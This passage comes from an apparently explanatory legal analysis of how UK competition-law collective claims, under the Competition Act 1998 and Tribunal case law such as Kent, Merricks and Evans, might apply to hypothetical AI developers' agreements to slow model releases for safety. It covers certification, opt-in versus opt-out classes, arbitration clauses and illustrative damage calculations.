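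*Le Patourel v BT* shows that a regulator's concerns may not be enough to win a claim. In 2017 Ofcom, the communications regulator, took the provisional view that people who bought a landline without broadband were paying too much. Prices had risen for years even though the wholesale cost of a line had fallen. BT promised to cut the monthly charge by £7 from April 2018, and Ofcom did not impose a price control. BT made this promise in a market review rather than under section 31A, but like a section 31A commitment, it ended the regulator's action without a finding that BT had broken competition law.

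Justin Le Patourel, a former Ofcom employee, then brought a claim for what customers had already overpaid, eventually valued at up to about £1.3 billion. The Tribunal certified the claim in 2021 despite BT's promise, but Le Patourel lost at trial in December 2024. The Tribunal found that BT was dominant and that its prices were excessive. The claim also required the prices to be unfair, and the Tribunal did not find that they were, partly because customers got some value from BT's brand and service.

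Kent began like Le Patourel, with a regulator having expressed concerns about the market without finding an infringement. But the claimant in Kent could also point to competitors with much lower prices. The Epic Games Store and the Microsoft Store charged 12% for distributing computer games, and Steam, the largest such store, charged its biggest developers about 20%, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award under collective proceedings regime*.

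Subscribers suing over an AI slowdown would need evidence as concrete as Kent's of what competition would have produced, and a regulator's general concern about the market would not be enough. They would not have to prove that prices were unfair, because that test applies to a dominant company's prices, not to agreements.

### When the CMA finds an infringement

An infringement decision is by far the most useful thing the CMA can give a claimant. Under section 58A, the decision binds the Tribunal once it is final, meaning the time for appealing has run out or all appeals have ended. The developers could then no longer argue that their agreement was lawful or that it qualified for the section 9 exemption.

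A CMA decision that an agreement was lawful would not bind the Tribunal, because section 58A covers only infringement decisions. The developers could use such a decision as evidence, but a claimant could still try to prove the CMA wrong. The section also does not cover new decisions by the European Commission, so a Commission fine over the same AI agreement would not establish an infringement in the UK.

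The BGL case shows the danger of relying on a decision before it is final. BGL owned the price comparison website Compare the Market. Its contracts with 32 home insurers prevented them from offering lower prices on competing comparison websites. In November 2020 the CMA concluded that this had restricted competition and fined BGL £17.9 million. A company called Home Insurance Consumer Action then relied on the CMA's decision in applying to bring a collective claim for people who had bought home insurance.

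BGL appealed to the Tribunal, which hears appeals against CMA decisions as well as damages claims. In August 2022 the Tribunal annulled the decision because the CMA had defined the market wrongly and had not proved that the contracts harmed competition. The consumers' claim had depended on that decision and never reached certification. The consumers could in theory have brought a standalone claim, but they would have had to prove the harm that the CMA had failed to prove, before the same Tribunal and without the CMA's powers to demand information.

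The CMA treated BGL's contracts as a restriction by effect, and a case against a common release test would probably also need proof of anticompetitive effects. A decision against a release test would therefore be more vulnerable on appeal than one against an agreed slowdown, which the CMA could probably treat as a restriction by object. A cautious representative could rely on the decision and also plead the infringement independently, so that the claim would survive if the decision were overturned. Preparing the standalone case as well would cost more.

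### How much weight the CMA's opinion carries

Kent and Apple disagreed about how far the Tribunal should rely on the CMA's market study. Apple argued that the CMA's conclusions were inadmissible, but accepted that the Tribunal could look at the evidence behind them, such as a consumer survey the CMA had commissioned.

In *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal gave the Competition and Markets Authority's market study "a high degree of respect". But it started with the evidence at trial, because lawyers can test that evidence by questioning witnesses. It then used the study to check its conclusions and fill gaps.

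One of those gaps was about safety. The experts disagreed over whether Apple's devices were more secure than Android ones, and the panel found much of their evidence anecdotal. It noted that the CMA had studied the question and found the two security models "broadly similar".

The CMA's market study also affected how much money was at stake. Google's app store had the same 30% headline commission as Apple's, which would have made Apple's price look normal. But the Tribunal refused to treat Google as a fair comparison because the study had cast doubt on competition between Android app stores. Competition Bulletin's *Kent v Apple* (2025), by the barrister Tristan Jones, finds this sensible for consistency between regulators and courts, but says it raises questions of fairness to a company in Apple's position. Apple had fewer rights to defend itself in the market study than it would have had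 in an infringement case. It has made the Tribunal's use of the study one of its grounds of appeal, so the Court of Appeal may soon have to decide how much weight opinions in market studies deserve.

Courts can also disagree with a competition authority. In *Crehan* (2006), a former pub tenant sued over a lease that had required him to buy beer from a particular supplier. The European Commission had found, in cases about other brewers, that similar leases helped to close the British market to competitors. The trial judge heard evidence and disagreed. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the judge was entitled to do so, although it accepted that the Commission's view might be "highly persuasive".

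In a claim over an AI agreement, the representative would probably begin with the CMA's 2023 and 2024 reports on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The reports discuss the risk that a few large companies could control the market. But they were initial reviews, much less detailed than the app store study, so Apple's objections would be stronger against them. The CMA also has no comparable study of how dangerous the models are. The Tribunal would presumably give more weight on that question to test results from the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models.

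The representative could expect little help from foreign rulings. In *Kent* the Tribunal did not rely on the opinions of foreign courts, or of any regulators other than the CMA and the European Commission, partly because it was unfamiliar with their systems. A ruling in *Buist* that the American companies had made an unlawful agreement would therefore carry little weight in itself. The Tribunal did use the practical results of foreign cases as evidence of what was feasible. If a foreign authority made developers replace a general slowdown with a narrower safety test, and the test worked, British claimants could argue that the slowdown had never been indispensable.

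An earlier successful private claim can partly make up for the lack of a CMA decision. App developers have their own collective claim against Apple, led by Sean Ennis. In *Dr Sean Ennis v Apple Inc and Others* (June 2026), the Competition Appeal Tribunal said that it could infer from Kent's victory that there was evidence for each step of Ennis's case, and described the claims as relatively strong for the purposes of certification. If subscribers won damages over an AI slowdown, business customers with a similar claim could expect that win to help them in the same way.

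The CMA can also give its opinion in a private case without joining either side. The Tribunal's rules allow the CMA to submit written observations, and it can ask to address the Tribunal in person. The CMA did both at Kent's trial, mostly on how to define the market, although it had closed its own investigation only months before. In an AI case, it might warn against a ruling that would discourage useful safety research, or one that would let competitors excuse almost any restriction by calling it a safety measure. Developers who had followed the CMA's informal advice would want it to explain that advice to the Tribunal, but they could not force it to.

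## Getting a class certified: consumers, business customers and excluded rivals

Whatever the CMA does, a collective claim cannot reach trial until the Tribunal has certified it. The tests in section 47B of the Competition Act 1998 and the Tribunal's rules come down to five questions:

1. Is it just and reasonable for this person to represent the class?
2. Do the members' claims raise the same, similar or related issues?
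3. Do the claims suit collective proceedings and aggregate damages?
4. Is there a workable method for proving loss across the class?
5. Should members have to opt in, or should the claim cover everyone who does not opt out?

In 2026 several large companies have focused on the fifth question, because an opt-in claim by a few hundred customers threatens them much less than an opt-out claim on behalf of everyone affected.

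### Who can represent the class

The representative must be able to act fairly for the class and to pay the defendants' costs if the claim fails, and must have no material interest that conflicts with the members' interests. The Tribunal also examines the plan for running the case, including how members will hear about it.

Applicants rarely failed this test before January 2025, when the Tribunal turned down Christine Riefa, a law professor who wanted to sue Apple and Amazon through a company she had set up. She claimed that a 2018 agreement limiting which resellers could sell Apple products on Amazon's marketplace had raised prices. The Tribunal was not satisfied that Riefa understood her funding agreement well enough, or was independent enough of her lawyers and funder, to protect the class. It did not base its refusal on any weakness in the claim itself.

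A new company took up the complaint in December 2025, when it applied for permission to serve a claim on the same defendants, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *JLP A&A Class Representative Limited v Apple Inc. and Others* (2026). The Tribunal revived the consumers' case over the reseller deal in September 2026, according to The News International's *Apple and Amazon face revived UK consumer lawsuit over marketplace pricing* (2026), after a delay of about twenty months. The sum at stake is $383 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & Amazon UK face revived $383 million price fixing lawsuit* (2026).

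Which? would be an obvious representative for chatbot subscribers. It already represents millions of iCloud users in a £3 billion claim against Apple that the Tribunal has certified, according to Global Legal Post's *Which? advances multibillion-pound class action against Apple*. An academic could also serve as representative but, after Riefa's experience, would be wise to take independent advice on the funding.

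A representative with ties to the AI industry would have more trouble. For example, a developer outside a safety agreement might fund a consumer claim because it wanted the Tribunal to strike the agreement down. If the defendants then offered subscribers a generous settlement on condition that the agreement stayed in place, the subscribers might want the money while the developer wanted a trial. A representative who answered to that developer would have the kind of conflict of interest the rules forbid.

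### Common issues and the Merricks ruling

Class members do not need identical claims. In a case about an agreed slowdown, every claim would depend on the same main questions: whether the companies agreed, whether the agreement was lawful, and when better models would have come out without it. Members would differ in how much they would have used those models, but that would not prevent certification.

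In *Merricks v Mastercard* (2020), the Supreme Court explained how to treat such differences. The shoppers' loss depended on how much of the card fees many different kinds of business had passed on to them over some sixteen years. The Tribunal had refused to certify the claim in 2017. It doubted there was enough data to estimate the loss, and objected that Merricks could not share out the damages according to what each person had lost.

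The Supreme Court held that the Tribunal had applied too strict a test. The Tribunal must decide whether claims are "suitable" for collective proceedings by comparing them with individual claims. If a shopper suing Mastercard alone would face the same gaps in the data, those gaps are no reason to refuse a collective claim. Aggregate damages likewise only have to be more suitable than working out each member's loss separately. When loss is hard to calculate in an ordinary case, courts make the best estimate they can rather than reject the claim. The Court also held that a representative may distribute aggregate damages without matching each payment to an individual loss. The Tribunal certified the claim in 2021.

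AI developers would probably argue at certification that nobody can know how good a chatbot would have been without the slowdown. Under *Merricks*, the Tribunal would leave most of that argument for trial, because a subscriber who sued alone would face the same uncertainty.

Developers would do better to argue about costs and benefits, which the Tribunal also considers when deciding whether a claim is suitable. RPC reports that the Tribunal now pays more attention to these, and to how the money would reach class members. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, two million subscribers lost £5.40 each, or £10.8 million in total. If a quarter of them claimed their share, they would receive only £2.7 million, and the case could easily cost more than that to run. A claim over a single short delay under a common release test may therefore be too small to certify, even if the delay was unlawful.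 A claim over a twelve-month slowdown with the same monthly loss would be worth £43.2 million.

### A workable method for proving loss

For the fourth question, the Tribunal borrowed a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Pro-Sys v Microsoft* (2013). The representative's economist has to propose a credible method for showing loss across the class and explain where the data will come from, but does not have to calculate the loss yet. The method should work as a "blueprint to trial", so that both sides know which documents and figures they will need.

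One economist's method can support more than one class. In 2025 the Tribunal jointly heard two claims against Amazon, one for consumers and one for retailers (the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Hammond & Stephan*, 2025). It accepted the method of the retailers' economist and held that the consumers could rely on part of it, according to Fountain Court's *Class action against Amazon certified* (2025), a summary by a barristers' chambers. In October 2026 the Tribunal provisionally allowed a consumer group to bring another claim, for £6.3 billion, on condition that the group coordinated parts of its case with two existing claims (Law360's *Amazon £6B Price Inflation Class Action Gets Provisional OK*).

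Claims by subscribers and business customers over the same AI agreement would probably follow this pattern, because both would need an estimate of when the withheld models would have been ready. Developers could then face several claims but only one main argument about release dates.

### Opt-in or opt-out after Evans

A claim that passes the first four tests may still go no further if, on the fifth, the Tribunal allows it only on an opt-in basis. Few people join an opt-in claim over a small sum, as the JJB football shirt case showed.

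Until December 2025 the case law favoured claimants on this point. Phillip Evans wanted to bring an opt-out claim for customers of several banks whose foreign exchange traders had shared sensitive information in chatrooms. Although the European Commission had already found infringements, most of the Tribunal's panel refused to allow an opt-out claim, and the Court of Appeal overruled them. The court treated the strength of a claim as a "neutral factor" in choosing between opt-in and opt-out, according to Linklaters' *The merits matter*.

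The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the Tribunal's decision. Its *Press Summary of Evans v Barclays Bank Plc and others* (2025) gives two main reasons. First, a weak claim counts strongly against opt-out proceedings, even when it is not weak enough for the Tribunal to throw it out, because the advantages these proceedings give claimants and the extra pressure they put on defendants are harder to justify. Second, class members who can practicably opt in should generally have to. Evans's class included sophisticated financial institutions that could have joined a claim, although none had shown any interest. It also included individuals and small firms that could not practicably have run an opt-in claim of their own, but their losses were a tiny fraction of the total.

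The Court added that there is no presumption either way. The Tribunal has to compare the advantages and disadvantages for both sides, and cannot favour opt-out simply because it helps people enforce their rights or deters wrongdoing.

Lord Sales and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the *Evans* judgment with Lady Rose, had dissented in *Merricks*, warning that claimants could exploit the opt-out procedure. *Evans* keeps the *Merricks* suitability test but gives that warning much more weight at the final stage.

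The most important detail for an AI claim is that the Tribunal found Evans had no plausible explanation of how the infringements had caused his class's losses, although he had no need to prove the infringements themselves. Claimants challenging an agreed slowdown could face the same problem. A signed agreement would make the infringement fairly easy to prove, but they might still struggle to show that any particular model would have come out sooner without it. The class's lawyers would need some evidence of that at the start, such as a developer's public announcement that it was holding back a finished model.

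*Evans* also limits how claimants can use decisions against other companies. The Court held that findings in a Commission decision against one bank were not admissible at trial as evidence of the facts against banks that were not parties to the decision. But at certification, the Tribunal can look at such a decision to see what evidence is likely to be available later. If a foreign authority condemned a slowdown involving two developers and its decision described their emails, a British claimant suing a third developer could point to those emails at certification, but would have to obtain them before trial.

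### Subscribers and free users

Four kinds of class might try to sue over a safety agreement, and their prospects differ a good deal.

| Class | Typical loss per member | Most likely form of claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers | A few pounds to a few tens of pounds | Opt-out | A plausible account of how the agreement caused the loss |
| Free users | No payment to compare | None, or part of a subscribers' claim | Showing a loss the law can compensate |
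| Businesses buying model access | From almost nothing to millions of pounds | Opt-out, perhaps with large customers opting in | Large customers who could join by choice |
| Rival developers refused access | Possibly the whole business | Individual claims | Little reason to act as a class |

Paying subscribers would have the best chance of getting an opt-out claim certified. Billing records would identify them, their claims would share the main issues, and few would fill in forms and follow a five-year lawsuit for £5.40. Developers could hardly argue that it was practicable for subscribers to opt in, so they would have to attack the strength of the claim instead.

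They could also argue that subscribers to different chatbots do not belong in one class, because an agreement might have delayed one company's model by six months and another's not at all. The representative could divide the class by product and estimate each group's loss separately. Subscribers to the undelayed product might still have a claim, because without the agreement, a better rival model could have forced that product's developer to cut the price or improve the service.

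**Free users** are more numerous but much harder to represent. The *Buist* plaintiffs left them out. The closest British precedent is Liza Lovdahl Gormsen's claim against Meta on behalf of Facebook users, who pay no money. She argues that Meta abused its dominance by making them hand over valuable personal data on unfair terms. In 2023 the Tribunal found her method for calculating their losses inadequate but gave her six months to improve it. It certified a reworked claim in February 2024.

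Gormsen's success shows that a free service does not rule out a claim, but her argument would not fit a slowdown well. She says that Meta took something of value from its users. A developer that delays a model takes nothing extra from free users, who keep the service they had. They might argue, probably correctly, that competition would have given them a better free model, but it is hard to put a monetary value on that improvement when the price would have been zero either way. After *Evans*, including free users in a subscribers' claim could harm it by making the whole case look weaker.

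### Business customers of different sizes

Businesses that buy access to AI models range from one-person firms to banks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown cost 5,000 UK businesses £40 million, and that the fifty largest lost £32 million of it. The other 4,950 would have lost £8 million, or about £1,600 each.

The representative would have to decide whether to include the fifty large customers in the class. If they were included, the developers could cite *Evans* to argue against opt-out proceedings, on the ground that companies with average losses of £640,000 can decide for themselves whether to sue. Without them, the claim would be worth only £8 million, which might not justify the cost of bringing it.

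Three disputes from 2026 concern this problem. The first is Sean Ennis's claim against Apple for app developers, which the Tribunal had certified as opt-out in November 2024. Apple applied to have the claim decertified in February 2026, two months after *Evans*, according to a Tribunal order. A defendant can therefore try to undo certification if the law changes. Apple argued that a small number of developers held most of the claim's value, according to Fountain Court's *Tribunal refuses Apple's application to decertify class action* (2026).

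Apple lost that application in June. The Competition Appeal Tribunal could draw on Kent's victory over the same App Store terms, and the claims might be "unusually strong", as quoted in Law360's *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action*. The result suggests a strong case can keep its opt-out status even when much of the money would go to companies that could sue for themselves. In the first claim over an AI safety agreement, the Tribunal would have no earlier victory to draw on.

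The second dispute is about Andreas Stephan's claim against Amazon on behalf of hundreds of thousands of marketplace sellers. Stephan says that Amazon's rules reduced their sales and made them pay higher fees. In May 2026 Amazon asked the Tribunal to let part of the class continue only on an opt-in basis (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Professor Andreas Stephan v Amazon.com Inc. & Others*, 2026). It wanted larger merchants to be included in the claim, worth an estimated £2.7 billion, only if they opted in (Law360, *Amazon Says Big Sellers Should Opt In To £2.7B Class Action*).

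Amazon's proposal is more modest than Apple's, because small sellers would stay in the claim automatically. It might suit AI cases. In the example above, the fifty large customers would have to opt in, and the other 4,950 would be included unless they opted out. But if few of the fifty joined, the claim would lose most of its value.

In the third dispute, an accountant wants to bring a £1.1 billion claim against the property website Rightmove on behalf of thousands of estate agents, over its allegedly excessive fees. At a hearing in November 2026, the accountant argued that only Rightmove would gain if the agents had to opt in, according to Law360's *Rightmove Alone Would Gain If £1B Claim Is Opt-In, CAT Told*. Estate agents are an interesting test because most are neither banks nor ordinary consumers. Many companies that build products on AI models are in the same position, with enough at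 stake to care about a claim but not enough to pay for one. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a ruling on Amazon's application or Rightmove's.

Businesses can still use the opt-out procedure after *Evans*. In August 2026 the Tribunal certified an opt-out claim against Google, worth an estimated £5 billion, on behalf of almost 900,000 UK advertisers (Law360's *Google £5B Search Ads Class Action Gets Green Light*). The average is roughly £5,600 per advertiser, although large advertisers must account for much more.

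A business may also stay out of an opt-in claim, however strong, because its product runs on one developer's model and it does not want to sue that developer by name. The representative could use this reluctance to argue that opting in is less practicable than it looks, especially if only a few developers sell models of the quality the business needs.

### Why excluded rivals would sue alone

The few developers cut off by a joint refusal of access could in principle form a class, but each would have enough at stake to sue alone, so after *Evans* the Tribunal would probably insist on opt-in proceedings. Their losses would also have little in common. One might have lost a product launch and another its main investor, and each would need its own evidence of the profits it would have made without the refusal.

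Suing individually also avoids the wait for certification, which would matter a great deal to a company without computing power. Achilles sued Network Rail alone and won on liability within about a year, less time than the average collective claim takes to reach its first certification hearing. An excluded developer could also ask for an interim injunction, though it would normally have to promise to compensate the defendants if the court later decided that the injunction should not have been granted.

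Several excluded developers could still share lawyers and experts by suing together as named claimants. If the refusal had already bankrupted one of them, its liquidator could bring the claim or sell it to someone who would.

A class would make more sense if the refusal affected many more companies. If the safety rules in Annex B required tests costing £500,000, and cloud providers enforced the rules, hundreds of start-ups might lose access at once. Many would have closed or moved on by the time anyone sued, but an opt-out claim could still include them.

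The excluded firms' customers could also form a class. The claim over Apple products has the same structure, because consumers say they paid more after two large companies agreed to keep resellers off a marketplace. A developer that settled with every rival it excluded could therefore still face a claim from those rivals' customers.

### Class members who want the restriction

Many chatbot subscribers might approve of an agreement to slow AI development, whereas victims of ordinary price-fixing rarely approve of the cartel. An opt-out claim would include these subscribers unless they opted out, so the representative would be suing on their behalf over an agreement they support.

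The Tribunal considered a milder form of this problem in the case about Amazon's sellers. BIRA, a trade body for independent retailers that wanted to run a rival claim, argued that Stephan had a conflict because some sellers in the class had allegedly benefited from the conduct he complained about. The Tribunal rejected this argument, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal refuses permission to appeal against certification* (2026). When Amazon made a similar argument at certification, the Tribunal called its approach "totally opportunistic" and noted that no class member had objected. The Court of Appeal refused Amazon permission to appeal against certification in February 2026, in *Professor Andreas Stephan v Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors* (2026).

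Developers who cited their customers' support for safety would risk the same reply. A subscriber who supports the slowdown loses nothing by receiving damages, and can opt out on principle. If 100,000 of two million subscribers did so, the claim would shrink by 5% and continue.

The conflict becomes more serious if the representative also asks for an injunction. A subscriber who thinks the agreement protects people from a dangerous model cannot keep that protection by opting out, because an injunction would end the agreement for everyone. Claiming only damages would reduce the problem but not remove it, since an agreement that breaks the Chapter I prohibition is void and the companies would be unlikely to continue with it after losing.

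The Tribunal would also find it harder to dismiss organised opposition from class members than an argument from the defendants. Members can ask to address the Tribunal at the certification hearing. If a group of subscribers did so with a survey showing that most of the class preferred slower releases, the Tribunal might have to take the point more seriously than it did in *Stephan*. The survey would probably be more useful to the developers on loss or on the section 9 exemption, where the value that customers place on safety is directly relevant, though it would not show that the agreement was lawful.

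Opposition could also affect the choice between opt-in and opt-out. Zekaria (2026), in *Amazon tells court UK mass claim must be changed*, reported Amazon's argument that the opt-out format was unfair because many sellers would probably not take part if they knew about the claim. AI developers could say the same about subscribers who support caution. A weakness of this argument is that people ignore small claims for many reasons. A subscriber who would not fill in a form for £5 may still think the company owes them the money.

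### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Some technology companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration or to give up the right to join a class action (a class waiver). These terms vary by company and country, and often between consumer and business accounts, so a representative would have to check which version applied when each loss occurred.

The Arbitration Act 1996 protects chatbot subscribers in the UK from arbitration clauses when their claims are small. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, unfair terms do not bind consumers, and the Act lists terms that hinder consumers from taking legal action as potentially unfair. A company cannot avoid these rules just by choosing Californian law for a contract closely connected with the UK. A class waiver in a chatbot subscription would therefore probably fail, although no UK court seems to have decided the point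 in collective proceedings.

Businesses are bound by the arbitration clauses they sign, and a court must normally put a claim on hold if such a clause covers the dispute. In *Microsoft Mobile v Sony* (2017), a buyer of phone batteries sued Sony over an alleged cartel, and the High Court held that the arbitration clause in their supply contract applied. The judge reasoned that the alleged price-fixing would also have broken Sony's contractual duty to negotiate prices in good faith, so the competition claim was closely connected with the contract. A claim over a slowdown could be similarly connected with an AI contract that promised access to the developer's best available model.

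Some clauses are narrower. In *Ryanair v Esso* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that a clause on which country's courts would hear disputes did not cover a claim over a fuel cartel when the airline had no claim for breach of contract. Whether a clause covers a competition claim can therefore depend on its wording and on the supplier's other promises.

Even a well-drafted arbitration clause gives a developer limited protection when it has acted together with others. Because each participant is normally liable for the whole loss, a business that must arbitrate with its own supplier could sue the other developers in the Tribunal instead. Those developers could then claim a contribution from the supplier, which might still have to pay even if the clause kept it from being a defendant.

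A class waiver in a business contract is harder to assess. Section 47B does not mention waivers, and a customer in an opt-out claim does nothing that would obviously break a promise not to sue as part of a class. Developers would probably ask the Tribunal to exclude such customers. The representative could reply that the waiver was meant for American class actions, or that a company should not be able to use its standard terms to block claims over an unlawful agreement.

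Developers who added a waiver after a claim had begun would face closer scrutiny, because the Tribunal supervises how defendants approach class members. In October 2026 it allowed Amazon to ask sellers for evidence, but only if Amazon told them that refusing would not harm their business relationship, according to Law360's *Amazon Can Seek Seller Evidence In £2.7B Data Misuse Claim*. The Tribunal would be unlikely to let an AI developer remove its customers from a claim by quietly updating its terms of service.

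## Proving and calculating loss from slower or withheld AI models

At trial, the class representative has to use the method the Tribunal accepted at certification to calculate the class's loss, and the developers' economists will challenge the resulting figure. If the agreement broke competition law but caused the class no loss, the class gets no damages.

### Some loss first, then how much

Damages should put claimants in the position they would have been in without the infringement. The Competition Appeal Tribunal explained how it works out that position in *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023), the first UK damages trial over the European truck cartel. Royal Mail and BT had ordered nearly 10,000 trucks from DAF during the cartel and said they had overpaid.

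Claimants must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the infringement caused them some loss. The Tribunal then estimates the amount, without requiring each figure to be proved to that standard. Where data are lacking, it relies on averages and reasonable judgment, an approach judges call the "broad axe". In 2019 the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a judge who is unsure should err on the side of under-compensation.

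The first step is therefore the riskier one for AI subscribers, because they lose the whole claim unless they show that some better model would probably have come out sooner. Once they have shown that, doubts about how much better it would have been should only reduce the award.

Section 47C lets the Tribunal award aggregate damages, so economists can estimate an average loss and multiply it by the size of the class. A subscriber who used a chatbot every day and one who forgot to cancel would count equally in that calculation.

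Claimants who say they lost money must also show a financial loss, but subscribers to a delayed model may have paid the same price throughout. They could argue that competition would have forced down the price of the old model, which is an ordinary overcharge. Or they could argue, like the plaintiffs in *Buist*, that the same price would have bought something better. The second argument is less familiar, but it has some support in *BritNed v ABB* (2018), a High Court case about an undersea power cable. The judge found that ABB had not inflated its profit margin, but still awarded damages of about €7.5 million. ABB's cable used more copper than an efficient design needed, and competition would have pushed ABB to make the design more efficient.

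### When the law presumes a loss

When the government planned the 2015 reforms, it rejected a presumption that cartels cause loss, but an EU directive later required one. Since March 2017, Schedule 8A to the Competition Act 1998 has required courts to presume that a cartel causes loss unless the defendant proves otherwise. Royal Mail and BT could not rely on this presumption because the truck cartel ended too early, but timing would not prevent claimants from relying on it in a case about an AI agreement made today.

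A standalone claimant can use the presumption without a CMA decision, but must first prove that the agreement was a cartel. The *Competition Act 1998* defines a cartel as an agreement or concerted practice between competitors that is aimed at coordinating their competitive behaviour or otherwise influencing competition. The Act's examples, which are not exhaustive, include price-fixing, production quotas and "anti-competitive actions against other competitors".

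An agreed slowdown would probably fit this definition. Developers who promise not to exceed a certain capability are coordinating one of the main things they compete on, and a ceiling on capability is similar to a production quota. They might reply that they were aiming at safety, not at competition, but this seems weak because they would have pursued safety by coordinating their behaviour. The joint access refusal fits even better, because it is directed at another competitor. A common release test is harder to classify, and a research-sharing agreement would normally fall outside the definition.

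The presumption could also help at certification. Evans lost his opt-out claim partly because he could not plausibly explain how the banks' conduct had caused his class's losses. His claim concerned conduct from before 2017, so he could not rely on the presumption. An AI class could rely on it, but the Tribunal would still want to know how the loss arose, because the presumption does not establish the amount. A class that relied on it without a credible estimate might win very little.

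### A formula for subscribers' loss

A simple estimate of what paying subscribers lost multiplies four numbers:

**class loss = paying subscribers × monthly price × months affected × share of value lost**

The last number is the difference between what subscribers got and what they would have got without the agreement, as a percentage of the price. The two cases below show the arithmetic using assumed figures, not estimates for any real product.

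| | Short delay | Long slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers (assumed) | 5 million | 5 million |
| Monthly price (assumed) | £20 | £20 |
| Months affected (assumed) | 6 | 24 |
| Share of value lost (assumed) | 4% | 10% |
| Class loss | £24 million | £240 million |
| Loss per subscriber | £4.80 | £48 |

In a real claim, the first two numbers would come from the developers' billing records, so the parties would argue mostly about the other two. Each percentage point of value lost is worth £6 million in the short case and £24 million in the long one.

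The period of loss may differ from the length of the agreement. On the first day of a slowdown, subscribers have lost nothing, because they have the best model that anyone has finished. The gap between the models they have and the ones they would have had then widens over time. If it grew steadily from zero to 10% over 24 months, the average would be 5% and the loss £120 million. Losses would continue after the agreement ended, until the developers caught up. If that took another year and the gap shrank steadily, subscribers would lose a further £60 million.

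Interest can add a good deal to damages. At the 8% simple annual rate the Tribunal used in *Kent*, three years' interest on £240 million is £57.6 million. In the trucks case, the Tribunal awarded BT only 2% above the Bank of England's base rate, which it called its conventional approach for commercial claimants.

### How the Tribunal estimated the truck overcharge

Economists for both sides in the trucks case used regression, a statistical method for separating the effect of one factor from those of others. They took DAF's records of UK truck sales from before, during and after the cartel, and adjusted the prices for differences in production cost, specification, demand and exchange rates. Their estimate of the overcharge was any difference that remained between prices in cartel years and other years.

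DAF's economist found no overcharge, while the claimants' economist, using largely the same data, estimated one of between 6.7% and 14.7%, depending on the period and type of truck. The latter's estimates averaged about 10% for Royal Mail and 11% for BT.

Much of the difference between the two sides' estimates came from whether they analysed prices in pounds or euros and how they treated the 2008 financial crisis. The Tribunal leaned towards DAF on the currency and thought the arguments about the crisis were more evenly balanced. It sided with the claimants in a third dispute, over the extra profit DAF made on trucks that met new emissions standards. The Tribunal settled on 5% without trying to build a better model. Cleary Gottlieb's *Reflections on Experts, Pass-On and Other Important Lessons from CAT Judgment* describes that figure as roughly the midpoint between the two sides.

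Royal Mail spent £260.6 million on the trucks and BT spent £45.0 million, so 5% came to about £13.0 million for Royal Mail and £2.2 million for BT, before interest and tax. That was around half of what they had claimed. The trial took 25 days, about twelve of them on expert evidence.

In the long slowdown above, the class's economist might say 10% and the developers' economist zero. If the Tribunal chose 5%, the award would be £120 million. But claimants would not necessarily get half of what they ask for. In the trucks case, the Tribunal first had to be satisfied that there was an overcharge, and it was persuaded partly because nearly all the major European manufacturers had tried to restrict price competition for 14 years. An AI slowdown might last one year, and nobody has comparable experience of how such agreements affect prices or quality.

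### Why the share of value lost is hard to prove

AI developers could respond to the 4% or 10% by pointing out that their models kept improving during the agreement. If they had also cut prices, a subscriber could be paying less for a better product than a year earlier, and might not seem to have been harmed much.

DAF made a similar argument, using timelines produced by its barrister to show that some contract prices had fallen while the cartel was operating. Royal Mail's basic price for one truck model, for example, fell from £40,653 in April 2001 to £35,050 in August 2003. The Competition Appeal Tribunal gave the timelines little or no weight. They covered only a few truck models, left out optional extras and did not show what Royal Mail would have paid without the cartel. Subscribers could likewise argue that improvement in AI models since last year does not show how good the models would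 have been without the agreement.

The claimants would need evidence that the parties would have progressed faster without the agreement. Internal release schedules from before the agreement would probably be the best source. An economist could also compare the parties with developers outside the agreement. Suppose both groups released a major model every four months before the agreement, and afterwards the outsiders kept to that pace while the parties slowed to every eight. That would be good evidence of a delay. It would be weaker if the parties had also run short of computing power, or if the outsiders had been catching up by copying methods the leaders had already discovered.

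The economists in the trucks case had about two decades of data, and the Tribunal still found serious gaps. Economists in an AI case would have a much shorter record of a market that changes faster, with few periods they could safely treat as normal.

Developers outside the agreement also affect the size of the loss. If one of them offered an equally good model at the same price, subscribers could have switched and lost little. The parties to the agreement would argue that anyone who stayed either did not value the improvement or failed to take reasonable steps to limit the loss. But subscribers may have stayed because they had years of conversations stored with one chatbot, or because their employer chose it.

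Weaker competition can also harm customers of developers outside the agreement. In *Kone* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people who bought lifts from a company outside a cartel could claim against the cartel's members, because the cartel had made it easier for that company to raise its prices. An outside AI developer might likewise have less reason to improve its model or cut its price if its main competitors had agreed to slow down. The class could then include that developer's customers as well as the parties' subscribers.

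The developers' strongest argument is probably that **some of the delay would have happened anyway**. A company may hold a model back because it failed an internal test or because the company lacked the chips to run it. The class can recover only for the additional delay the agreement caused. If each developer in the short case would have waited four of the six months on its own, only two months count, and the loss falls from £24 million to £8 million. Dated records of a developer's own safety decisions could therefore greatly reduce the damages it owes, but they could also undermine its exemption defence.

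Once the economists have agreed on the length of the delay, they must estimate its value in money. They could survey subscribers, or compare what people pay for plans with older and newer models. If a plan costs £18 with last year's model and an otherwise identical one costs £20 with this year's, that suggests the older model is worth 10% less to subscribers. The developers might argue that they would have charged more for the better model, so subscribers would have gained less. DAF made a related argument that it earned higher margins on its cleaner trucks because customers were willing to pay for other improvements it had made at the same time. The Tribunal was unconvinced, pointing out that companies in a competitive market often have to improve their products without earning more on each one.

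Another part of the trucks judgment is less helpful to subscribers. The manufacturers had coordinated prices and the launch dates of cleaner engines, and the Tribunal did not see why a delay alone would have cost Royal Mail or BT money, even if it harmed the environment. UK operators gained nothing commercially from cleaner engines, which in some cases cost more to run. Subscribers would therefore have to show that the withheld improvement was worth something to them. This should be easier for a programmer waiting for a better coding model than for someone who mostly asks for recipes, and an average across the class has to include both.

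### Whether avoided harm reduces the damages

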